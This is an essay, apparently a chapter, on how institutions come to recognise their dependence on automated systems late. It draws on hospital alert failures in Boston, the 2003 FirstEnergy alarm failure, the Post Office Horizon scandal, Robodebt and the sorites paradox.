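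One alert concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that can disturb the thyroid gland. This happens often enough to make monitoring worthwhile. Among Australian patients who had follow-up thyroid tests, more than a quarter developed a thyroid disorder within 18 months of starting the drug, according to *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*. The Boston hospital wanted patients to have a thyroid test every year, so its alert appeared when a patient had taken the drug for at least a year without a test in the past year.

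In November 2009 the hospital's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. It failed only for patients who started afterward, and they wouldn't have triggered it until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect during the first year. The number of alerts then slowly declined as patients with the old code stopped treatment and patients with the new one replaced them.

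Adam Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013. He was demonstrating the hospital's record system for a study of different vendors' software, and chose this alert as an example. The alert did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the fault the next day, after missing it for more than three years.

To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. The model projected 33,293 alerts for the faulty period, but only 23,519 appeared, so an estimated 9,774 were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller because one patient could trigger several alerts.

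The team then graphed the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and immediately noticed another gap. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children, but an alert that prompted doctors to order the tests for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed only in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition specified a value to match, so the software treated both as false and the alert stopped appearing. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working.

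The other two faults produced too many alerts:

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated error | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | A changed drug code | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing | By chance in a demonstration |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Stray conditions in the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Researchers' graphs, after the alert had resumed |
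| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | Many users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A fault in an outside drug-classification service | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users reported it almost immediately |

After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears, an error doctors could hardly miss. In the antiplatelet case, the software prompted doctors to prescribe drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking them. Users complained quickly, and finding the cause took most of the 19 days.

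These four cases are comparable because the hospital, the record system and many of the users were the same. An unwanted alert interrupts a doctor, whereas a missing one leaves the doctor with slightly less to do. Size may also explain part of the difference, since the antiplatelet fault produced about 3,700 extra alerts a day and the lead fault suppressed about 208. Four cases can't separate the two effects, but the missing lead alerts show that Star and Ruhleder's phrase is too broad, because breakdown makes a technology visible only if it disrupts something people are paying attention to.

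Wright and colleagues counted missing alerts, not missed tests or injured patients, so their study does not establish that testing depended on either of the alerts that failed. Doctors may have ordered many of the tests from memory, and a child who missed a lead test at two could still trigger the alert for three-year-olds, which was working. We know that the alerts failed, but not the value of *q*, the chance that nobody made up for the failure. To estimate *q*, someone would have to compare how many patients got their tests while the alerts worked and while they did not.

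Hospital staff were supposed to document each rule change in a separate database, but it showed no change to the lead alert since 2006. An automatic log of changes was also faulty, so the investigators restored old backup tapes and compared the rules on them. They found that somebody had removed the stray conditions in 2011, again without documenting it, so the hospital had no usable record that the alert had ever failed.

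### How hospitals find such failures

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 said their organizations had had at least one malfunction in decision support, and 19 said malfunctions happened at least once a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to underlying codes, each reported by 18 respondents.

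The officers mostly learned of malfunctions from other people. Twenty-four had received reports from users, and 14 had noticed a problem while using the system themselves. Only nine had found one through ongoing testing and six by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident that the hospital could prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very or not at all confident.

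We can't tell from the survey how common malfunctions are in American hospitals. The researchers invited members of a professional mailing list to reply, and officers who had experienced trouble may have been more likely to answer. Nobody checked the details of the malfunctions they reported. Respondents could report only the failures they knew about, which biases the results in the other direction. If most of them relied on users to notice problems, their answers probably included many unwanted alerts and few silent failures.

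Later research found the same kinds of fault elsewhere. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from various healthcare organizations, all involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. They included both false alerts and missing ones. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body. For example, if software treats a skin cream like a pill, it may count a patient as already receiving a drug and withhold a reminder to prescribe it. These cases make the Boston hospital look less unusual, but they can't show how often such faults occur.

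To find silent failures without relying on users, the 2016 study recommended testing alerts in the live system after every change and monitoring how often they appear. Even a simple monitor would probably have caught the lead alert when its count dropped to zero. The amiodarone alert would have been harder to catch, because its count fell so gradually that a monitor comparing each week with the week before might have found nothing. The monitor would have needed to compare the count with a fixed standard, such as the number of patients taking the drug.

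A hospital could also keep a fictitious patient in its records who should trigger an alert, and check regularly that the alert appears. Wright's demonstration unintentionally served as such a check. But a test patient set up before November 2009 would presumably have kept the old drug code. The alert would then have kept appearing for that patient while failing for new ones, which could have falsely reassured the hospital.

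### FirstEnergy's alarms

A silent failure at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electric utility, contributed to the blackout of August 14, 2003. The blackout cut power to 50 million people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Much of what we know about that afternoon comes from *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, from April 2004.

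A power grid has far more lines, switches and voltages than people can watch at once. FirstEnergy's operators depended on a computer to sound an alarm and show a message when something important changed. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system generally went on collecting accurate information. The operators could have checked the grid by repeatedly going through many separate displays, but they didn't know the alarm software had failed, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

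Several protections might have revealed the failure, but none did. A control system can raise an alarm when its own alarm software stops, but FirstEnergy's was not set up to do so. At 2:41 the main server running the alarm software failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm software was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. In the control room, charts that normally traced changing conditions showed flat lines, and there is no sign that any operator noticed or reported this.

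The computer support staff received automatic pages about the servers and restarted the main one by 3:08. Their diagnostics indicated that every expected process was running, but the alarm software was still frozen. They hadn't told the operators about the server failures, and they didn't ask whether alarms were arriving. The operators could have noticed that no alarms were coming, but neither group connected the missing alarms to the server failures until an operator told the support staff about the alarms at 3:42.

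*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the July 2004 report by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, says that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software. The task force's times give 88 minutes. NERC would have expected scores of routine alarms in that much time on a typical day. Their absence was a clue, but to notice it an operator would have had to think about how many alarms there should have been. *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*, in the construction industry magazine ENR, dates the realization to 3:41, when the control room lights flickered.

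The operators also received information by telephone from outside the failed system. At 2:32, a neighboring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected. The operator had received no alarm about it and dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant. The Register (2004) reported that the operators trusted their systems enough to discount several such warnings. This was not simply careless, because if the alarms had been working, the lack of one would have been a good reason to doubt a caller. A silent failure is dangerous partly because it can lead people to reject accurate information from other sources.

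Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, though each was carrying less power than its rated limit. Trees had caused no known sustained outages on these lines in the previous three years, so here too a good record was little help in detecting a growing danger. The task force found that the operators could not recognize the worsening situation without alarms. After another major line failed at about 4:06, the spreading outages were difficult or impossible to stop.

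The Midwest grid operator, MISO, was also supposed to be watching, but it could not be relied on to notice what FirstEnergy missed because its own software was out of service. The software normally estimated the state of the regional grid every five minutes. Around midday an analyst turned off the automatic schedule to fix a problem, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. His colleagues discovered this at about 2:40, but missing information about a line elsewhere kept the software from working properly for most of the next hour. MISO still considered these tools to be under development.

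The alarms were almost essential, because nothing reliably made up for a silent failure in time. Yet the operators could have done much of the alarms' job themselves, so the chance that nothing would stop the harm depended less on their skill than on whether they knew they were needed. NERC concluded that if someone had told them at 3:08 that the alarms were still not working, they could have found the failed line on their screens and taken callers' warnings more seriously.

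NERC blamed the blackout on decisions and omissions by people and organizations, and refused to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. The omissions included FirstEnergy's lack of any way to detect an alarm failure and of a procedure for telling operators about one. NERC's report comes close to recognizing the transfer of control, because it recorded the operators' dependence on the alarms and identified who should have provided for it. FirstEnergy had used that control system since 1995. If operators depended on the alarms from the beginning, recognition lagged by about nine years, but the investigators did not trace how that dependence had developed.

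### Visible to whom?

Many scholars of infrastructure reject the idea that it is invisible until it breaks down. *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016) notes that this often repeated claim is contested. *Now You See It* (2021) argues that the claim is plausible only if a technology's function comes mainly from its design. If the function depends on constant maintenance and repair, the people who do that work see the technology all the time and don't need a breakdown to notice it.

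*Internet-human infrastructures* (2020) describes StreetNet, a computer network in Havana maintained by thousands of volunteers, who string its cables between houses in full view of the street. Star and Ruhleder also qualified the idea that working infrastructure goes unseen. They wrote that a cook uses the water system to make dinner, while for a plumber it is the job. New Alphabet School's *Scaffolding hard and soft critical and generative infrastructures* recalls a remark by Star and Geoffrey Bowker that rails are infrastructure to a railroad engineer only when the engineer is a passenger.

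A technology is also visible to people it doesn't serve. Star and Ruhleder pointed out that the internet does not work for a blind person without a Braille terminal. That person can tell that others depend on the internet without waiting for it to break down. But only people who know what should have happened can recognize a failure. Parents of a two-year-old in Boston had no way to know that an alert about lead had not appeared on their doctor's screen.

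The objection is right about equipment, but people who know the equipment well may not know who depends on it. FirstEnergy's support staff maintained the servers and knew when they failed, but did not know that the operators had lost their alarms. A maintainer can measure how often a machine breaks down, which bears on *p*, the chance of a dangerous output. But a maintainer does not normally check whether people have the skill, the time and the view of the situation they would need to manage without the machine. So the explanation holds best in a narrower form, which is that people may see that automation is working without seeing that its fallback has been lost.

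Even this narrower version is incomplete. At the Boston hospital, Wright and colleagues were surprised to learn that users had often known about malfunctions that the software developers and patient safety leaders were mostly unaware of. At FirstEnergy, staff told investigators that the alarm software had failed before, though not in the same way, and the company had already decided to replace the control system. NERC found that earlier blackout studies had identified the need for better tools to show operators the condition of the grid, and that NERC itself had no systematic way of checking whether anyone had acted on those findings. The silent alarms kept the operators unaware of the danger that afternoon, but they don't explain why nobody had prepared for an alarm failure in the years before.

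## Warnings that were known and set aside

Staff at FirstEnergy knew before the 2003 blackout that their alarm software could fail, and people at Boeing asked about the 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor before anyone died. Recognition may therefore come late because institutions refuse to admit a dependence on automation that they know about or could easily discover. They may refuse because admitting it is expensive. A company that records that its system can be wrong may have to stop using it, compensate the people it harmed and reopen old decisions, and it can avoid all of this, at least for a while, by recording nothing.

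### Strategic ignorance

In *The Unknowers* (2019), the sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term *strategic ignorance* for actions that create or exploit unknowns to avoid liability for earlier actions. For instance, an official might decline to commission a test, or might leave an unwelcome report in draft. The "amoral calculator" that Vaughan argued against has to know the risk to weigh it, whereas a strategically ignorant manager avoids learning how large it is.

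Strategic ignorance means avoiding evidence because of what it would oblige one to do. From outside, it looks much like honest misjudgment, in which people examine the evidence and reach the wrong conclusion, because in both cases an institution insists that a faulty system works. To show strategic ignorance, we need a record of an inquiry that someone could have made but did not, and evidence that they chose not to because of the consequences the answer would have had.

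A simple calculation suggests why warnings may not help. Suppose an inquiry costs almost nothing and has a probability *π* of finding a fault, in which case the organization must pay *L* in refunds and reopened cases. If the organization doesn't look, an existing fault may still come out later, with probability *r*, and then cost *D*. The expected cost is *πL* for looking and *πrD* for not looking, so not looking is cheaper whenever *L* is greater than *rD*, regardless of *π*. An organization that considered only its own costs would then avoid the inquiry even if it were almost sure there was a fault. Managers who expect to leave before the fault comes out have even less reason to look. Most people also care about the harm itself, which this calculation leaves out, so it describes only the worst case.

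### How Horizon decided what a branch owed

The British Post Office is the strongest case for this explanation. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. Before 1999, they generally did their accounts by hand. Each week, a subpostmaster added up the branch's receipts and payments, worked out how much cash there should be, and counted the cash. If the two figures differed, the subpostmaster could look for the reason in papers kept at the branch.

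In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system developed by ICL, which Fujitsu owned and later absorbed. Staff entered each transaction at a terminal, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. Subpostmasters still counted the cash and declared the accounts to be true, but they now compared their count with a figure from software whose underlying records they could not examine. Horizon therefore effectively controlled what subpostmasters owed, although they kept formal authority over their accounts.

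Until 2005, when the Post Office removed the option, a subpostmaster could place a disputed amount in a suspense account while somebody looked into it. Subpostmasters then had to make up any shortfall, or agree to settle it later, to close the accounts and continue trading. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon offered no way to dispute a shortfall on the screen, so subpostmasters had to telephone a helpline. Their contract made them liable for losses they caused by negligence, carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated shortfalls as their debts without first showing that any of these was the cause. A subpostmaster who could not pay and declared that the missing cash was there risked a charge of false accounting.

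Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him, and in January 2007 a judge ruled that he owed about £26,000. He had no lawyer at the trial, and the Post Office's costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. According to a document later shown to the public inquiry, the Post Office's solicitor wrote that the case was meant to defend Horizon and deter other subpostmasters from making similar allegations, not to recover money.

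The Post Office also brought criminal prosecutions itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 700 branch managers were convicted and around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted, as Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

### A presumption adopted in public

The courts should have been the last check on wrong figures from Horizon, but the law on computer evidence changed just as the Post Office was installing the system. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A party could use a computer's document to prove a fact only if it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. It also had to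 show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document's accuracy.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacement. It thought the section did not address the main causes of error, and that parties would find it harder to comply as computers became more complex. It relied on the legal scholar Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from mistakes in the data people enter. It also expected the common law to be enough without the section, because courts already presumed that mechanical devices such as speedometers and traffic lights were working unless there was evidence to the contrary.

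Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in April 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer had been operating correctly. The presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked. Parliament had already removed a similar requirement from civil cases, and Computer Weekly notes that the presumption applies in both civil and criminal courts.

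This transferred control from an independent safeguard, the requirement of proof, to the software's own output. Unlike AECL's decision to leave interlocks out of the Therac-25, it happened in public, after a consultation and a published report. Yet the Law Commission described it as removing a burdensome formality. The Commission's mistake was honest by the test above, because it asked for evidence, gave its reasons and had no past convictions to protect.

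Horizon's faults did not fit the Commission's description of computer error. A false shortfall of a few thousand pounds looked the same as a real one, so nobody could detect it immediately, and it could appear even if the staff had entered everything correctly. The comparison with speedometers was also weak. A police officer can check a speedometer against another instrument, but by the time a branch's case came to court, there was often no other complete account to compare with Horizon's.

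A presumption based on general reliability can also mislead when a prosecutor selects cases because something looks wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year software errors cause false shortfalls at 10 of 10,000 branches, and theft causes real ones at 10 others. The software made no error at 99.9 percent of the branches, but half of the shortfalls are false. The Post Office prosecuted people with shortfalls, so Horizon's good performance elsewhere was very weak evidence of their guilt.

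Defendants needed evidence of faults to rebut the presumption, and most of it was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Their remaining protection therefore depended on the prosecutor disclosing evidence against its own system.

Probable Futures, a research project, told the Ministry of Justice that the presumption had led to miscarriages of justice. Keeping section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters, though, because the rule was easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, without requiring a computer expert. Long after the repeal, Fujitsu's employees kept giving courts statements that closely followed section 69's wording, and the High Court found in 2019 that one such passage came from a standard template. If section 69 had survived, the Post Office might have satisfied it with the same template,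 but defendants would at least have had a formal opening to ask how the witness knew the system was working.

### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Some people knew of problems before most branches had Horizon. In 1998 an internal team at ICL reported serious weaknesses in the code that handled branch accounts. Two years later, managers closed a recommendation to rewrite it because they had chosen to keep paying for maintenance rather than pay for a rewrite. They had considered the problem and its cost, though this does not establish that they expected anyone to go to prison because of the code.

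The Post Office received an independent warning in a civil dispute with a subpostmistress in Cleveleys, Lancashire. Jason Coyne, a computer expert instructed for both sides, concluded that the technology in her branch was "clearly defective". In 2004 the Post Office settled with her on confidential terms, so no court ruled on his findings.

The best evidence of strategic ignorance dates from August 2010, when subpostmasters' complaints had reached the press and Members of Parliament. The Post Office manager responsible for branch accounting wrote a report that defended Horizon and advised against an independent review. He explained that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court, and that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". He added that the Court of Appeal might then question past convictions and prison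 sentences. These objections concerned the consequences of holding a review, whatever it found. He later told the inquiry that he had been asked only for the reasons to have confidence in Horizon.

That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug in a new version of the system. When a subpostmaster followed certain steps in closing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the central records. The branch then believed its accounts balanced when, according to the Post Office, they did not. A note of the meeting recorded about 40 affected branches and a total loss of about £20,000. The risks it listed included branches losing confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and the bug affecting legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. One proposed remedy was to alter a branch's figures remotely, which, according to the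 note, could raise questions of "tampering".

A Post Office lawyer received a copy of the note three days before the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey accused of stealing nearly £75,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon, but the Post Office did not give them the note. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. After the verdict, the lawyer wrote in an email that he hoped it would discourage other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". He told the inquiry that he had not known of any bugs until 2013. The note concerned a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so a lawyer who read it could have thought it irrelevant to her case. But the people at the meeting had seen a connection with disputed cases.

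By July 2013 the Post Office's senior lawyers must have known about the problem. That month Second Sight, forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported on defects that had affected 76 branches. A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had known of bugs and failed to tell the courts. Clarke advised against using the engineer as a witness again. The engineer later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

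The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting and had outside lawyers review earlier cases, but convicted subpostmasters did not see Clarke's advice until 2020. If the Post Office had still honestly believed in its evidence, it would have had little reason to cut back its prosecutions and keep the explanation from people it had already convicted. "Strategic ignorance" is perhaps too mild a term for its conduct by then, because it had the information and withheld it.

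### The judgment and the inquiry

The subpostmasters had to go to court to prove problems with Horizon that were already recorded in the Post Office's files. Alan Bates, whose contract the Post Office had ended in 2003, led a group of 555 claimants. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the original version was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. A few days before the ruling, the Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

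In October 2020 the Post Office said it would not oppose most of the first large group of criminal appeals. This is a reasonable date for when it recognized its dependence on Horizon, because it accepted that convictions had rested on unreliable data and that it had to answer for them as prosecutor. The first prosecutions based on Horizon data were in about 2000, so recognition came roughly 20 years later. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew. The judges added that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a definite loss. In May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

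The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume, summarized in *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), covers compensation and the "disastrous" effects on the people accused. In it, the inquiry also concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at the very least should have known that the original Horizon was capable of error. Even so, the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

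"Knew or should have known" could describe both someone who read the 2010 note and someone who never asked a question. The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who did what. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote on July 8 that he would publish the five remaining volumes together and was still some months from finishing. He must first warn the people and institutions he intends to criticize and consider their replies. By then he had sent the warnings for two of the volumes.

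The police are waiting for the report before they set a timetable for their own investigation. Rowe reports that they are focusing on 15 suspects, 12 of whom they have interviewed under caution, and have more than 50 people of interest. The problem of many hands may have delayed recognition of Horizon's faults, and it is now also delaying judgment on the individuals.

### The presumption in 2026

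Courts still generally trust computers, even though Horizon has been discredited. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption behind this trust was still suitable, summarizing it as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. It proposed limiting any reform to software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The government came close to recognizing the dependence it had created 25 years earlier, but it did not say who should be responsible for the software's reliability.

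Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) includes an amendment, debated in February 2026, that would have restored section 69. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a more flexible amendment that would have ended the presumption. Courts could have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament records that she withdrew the amendment after the minister favoured dealing with the matter through the rules of criminal procedure.

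The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which makes those rules, discussed the subject on May 1. According to its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members considered the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved amendments meant to improve compliance with existing law on business records and on computer output that depends on what people enter. They sent the amendments to ministers to discuss with the Lords who had taken part in the debate. The amendments leave the presumption in place. They may also miss the fault that mattered most in Horizon, since checking what a person typed does not reveal what the software did with it.

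The committee faced a real difficulty because computer output appears in a great many prosecutions, and a defendant with no reason to doubt it could use a strict rule to cause delay. Rejecting a safeguard as too burdensome need not be strategic ignorance, as long as people examine the risk and state the burden openly. But other countries seem to manage with stricter rules. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, cited a letter from the minister about France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols. He pointed out that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. He also asked about civil cases like Castleton's, which criminal procedure rules cannot cover, and Parallel Parliament quotes him calling the remaining presumption an "absurdity".

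### Robodebt

Australian officials had legal advice against the automated system widely known as Robodebt before it began. The system was designed to identify welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported, by comparing their reports with annual income figures from the tax office. Because benefits depended on income in each two-week period, the software divided the annual figure by 26.

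Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would spread her income evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate a debt as if she had earned that amount while on benefits, when she had earned nothing.

Before the scheme, staff reviewed these discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll records. They investigated roughly 20,000 cases a year. From 2016 the system sent people letters telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the system averaged their income and issued a debt, generally without anyone checking the result. By early 2017 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Only the recipients were left to catch mistakes, and many lacked the records to correct them.

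Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in December 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal left out this problem and indicated that no new legislation was needed. The government expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, and changing the law would have meant asking Parliament to approve the method openly.

Complaints grew quickly once the letters went out. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017. The department gave him newer advice that accepted averaging as a last resort. His report that April criticized how the scheme treated people but did not rule on whether it was lawful. The government cited the report in its defense.

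In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He reached the same conclusion in several other cases that year. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each one bound the government only in the case at hand. The government did not appeal, which avoided the risk of a public ruling that applied more widely. In August 2018 a law firm sent the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never had it finalized.

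The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice had no legal basis and shortly before it conceded a test case in court. Recognition therefore came a little over three years after staff checks were removed. In 2021 the judge who approved a settlement for the victims was inclined to see the scheme as a massive blunder rather than a conspiracy, because he had not seen enough evidence that senior people knew it was unlawful. Two years later a Royal Commission had many more documents and could compel witnesses. Its head, Catherine Holmes, described "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light".

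Holmes also explained why the checks had failed. Officials were eager to deliver the savings their ministers wanted and showed little interest in whether the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman and the tribunal did not seriously hinder it, partly because the department controlled what the Ombudsman saw and could ignore tribunal decisions that nobody else would read. Both bodies were independent, but neither could force the government to confront whether the scheme was legal for every recipient at once.

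### Did officials understand the dependence?

These documents show what some people knew about faults, but they are weaker evidence that the same people understood how much depended on the system. All large programs have known bugs, and a Fujitsu engineer who recorded and fixed one might not have known that a court would treat the affected figure as proof of theft. A Post Office prosecutor might have known what the court was relying on without seeing the engineers' records. Knowledge was divided in much the same way between FirstEnergy's support staff and its operators.

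The note from autumn 2010 combined the two kinds of knowledge by mentioning both a bug and the legal cases. But the bug affected about 40 branches and Fujitsu could correct it, so readers could have seen it as an isolated embarrassment and still believed that Horizon was sound. The manager who argued against an independent review may have believed the same, since his report gave many reasons for confidence. A person can sincerely believe in a system and also avoid testing it because the result might be expensive. McGoey's account allows for this mixture, but the mixture makes motives hard to prove.

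Officials on the Robodebt scheme have less of an excuse for overlooking the role of automation. The projected savings depended on issuing far more debts than staff could check, so the people who planned the scheme must have understood that software would do the work, but some of them avoided a clear answer about the law.

As with drift, hindsight can make the record look more damning than it was, and nobody has counted the organizations that refused similar reviews of systems that turned out to be reliable. The August 2010 report is still persuasive because its author gave, at the time, the reason for refusing a review. Strategic ignorance can't explain the transfer made by the repeal of section 69, though the presumption later made it easier for the Post Office to avoid looking.

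The subpostmasters harmed by Horizon were the first to see it fail. They had reported unexplained shortfalls since its early months, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. A subpostmaster who believed this had no way to tell a software error from her own mistake. AECL had given the hospital in Yakima similar assurances about the Therac-25. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026) dates the start of Bates's campaign to 2003 and the founding of the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance to November 2009. The Post Office had been in a position to see the pattern all along, but subpostmasters could see it only once they compared their experiences.

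Postmasters who disputed shortfalls recorded by the Post Office's Horizon system were easy to disbelieve, because the shortfalls made them suspects. The more money Horizon wrongly showed as missing, the stronger their apparent motive to blame the computer. Welfare recipients in Australia had a similar problem, since a letter alleging undeclared income cast doubt on whatever they then said about their income. In July 2025 the chair of the Post Office, Nigel Railton, apologized and admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office 2025).

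## Whether there was a point to mark at all

When the Post Office's chair admitted that it had not listened to postmasters, he already knew that Horizon's figures had been wrong. People who study late recognition usually start from a known failure such as this and look back for the moment when the institution should have recorded its dependence on automation. Skeptics doubt that there was such a moment. They can make two arguments, which need separate answers: that "load-bearing" is too vague to start applying on any particular day, and that people see a missed turning point only because they know what happened next.

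### A check that shrinks by one case a day

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 1,000 claims a day, and clerks at first check all of them. Each day after that, they check one claim fewer, choosing the claims at random. They catch every error in the claims they check, and nobody catches errors in the rest. The chance that nothing stops a wrong decision, *q*, then rises slowly:

| Day | Claims the clerks check | *q* |
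|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every one | 0 |
| 500 | One in two | 0.5 |
| 900 | One in ten | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | None | 1 |

A skeptic can argue as follows:

1. On day 0, the software is not load-bearing.
2. If the software is not load-bearing on one day, checking a single claim fewer the next day does not make it so.
3. If there was a first day on which it was load-bearing, the loss of a single check must have made it so.
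4. Therefore there was no first day, and the office can't have failed to record it.

The second premise is hard to deny, because *q* changes by only 0.001 a day. But applying it 1,000 times leads to the absurd conclusion that the software is not load-bearing even when nobody checks anything. This is a version of the sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides and named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains, the reasoning works equally well in reverse. Starting from day 1,000, one could "prove" that the software was already load-bearing when the clerks checked every claim.

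Most philosophers who work on vagueness think something is wrong with the argument, but they disagree about what. Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, so there was a first day on which the software was load-bearing, but the office could not have known which. Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making the word precise. Each gives a first day, so they accept that there was one, although it isn't true of any particular day that it was the first. Degree theorists think that "the software is load-bearing" can be partly true and becomes truer as the checks decline. Contextualists think the boundary moves with the context, so it never seems to lie between the two days someone is comparing.

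All these replies have drawbacks. For example, even supporters of the epistemic view grant that it is counterintuitive, and degree theorists have to justify the numbers they assign. The degree theory suits automation best, because *q* is a matter of degree. But none of the replies would give the office a date, so a more modest skeptic can still say that nobody could have identified the day the software became essential.

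### Lines that people draw anyway

The office can choose a date without having to discover one. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is useful because drivers and police both know where it is, even though a driver at 51 is hardly more dangerous than one at 50. Lawmakers can also leave the line vague. In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers a 1917 Ohio case about a law requiring drivers to keep to a "reasonable" speed, and tries to answer the objection that such words give people too little guidance. In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, he acknowledges that, in practice, people may apply a word like "reasonable" to themselves differently than the officials who enforce it would.

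That difficulty would be serious for automation. If the rule required only "adequate" human backup, the office itself would decide day to day what was adequate, and an inspector might not judge it until after an accident. If the rule set a number in advance, both would at least apply the same test.

Judges have to decide a case even when the law is too vague to settle it. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) treats resolving such disputes as an independent duty of judges. Similarly, the benefits office has to decide how many clerks to employ whether or not philosophers can agree on the first day of automated control.

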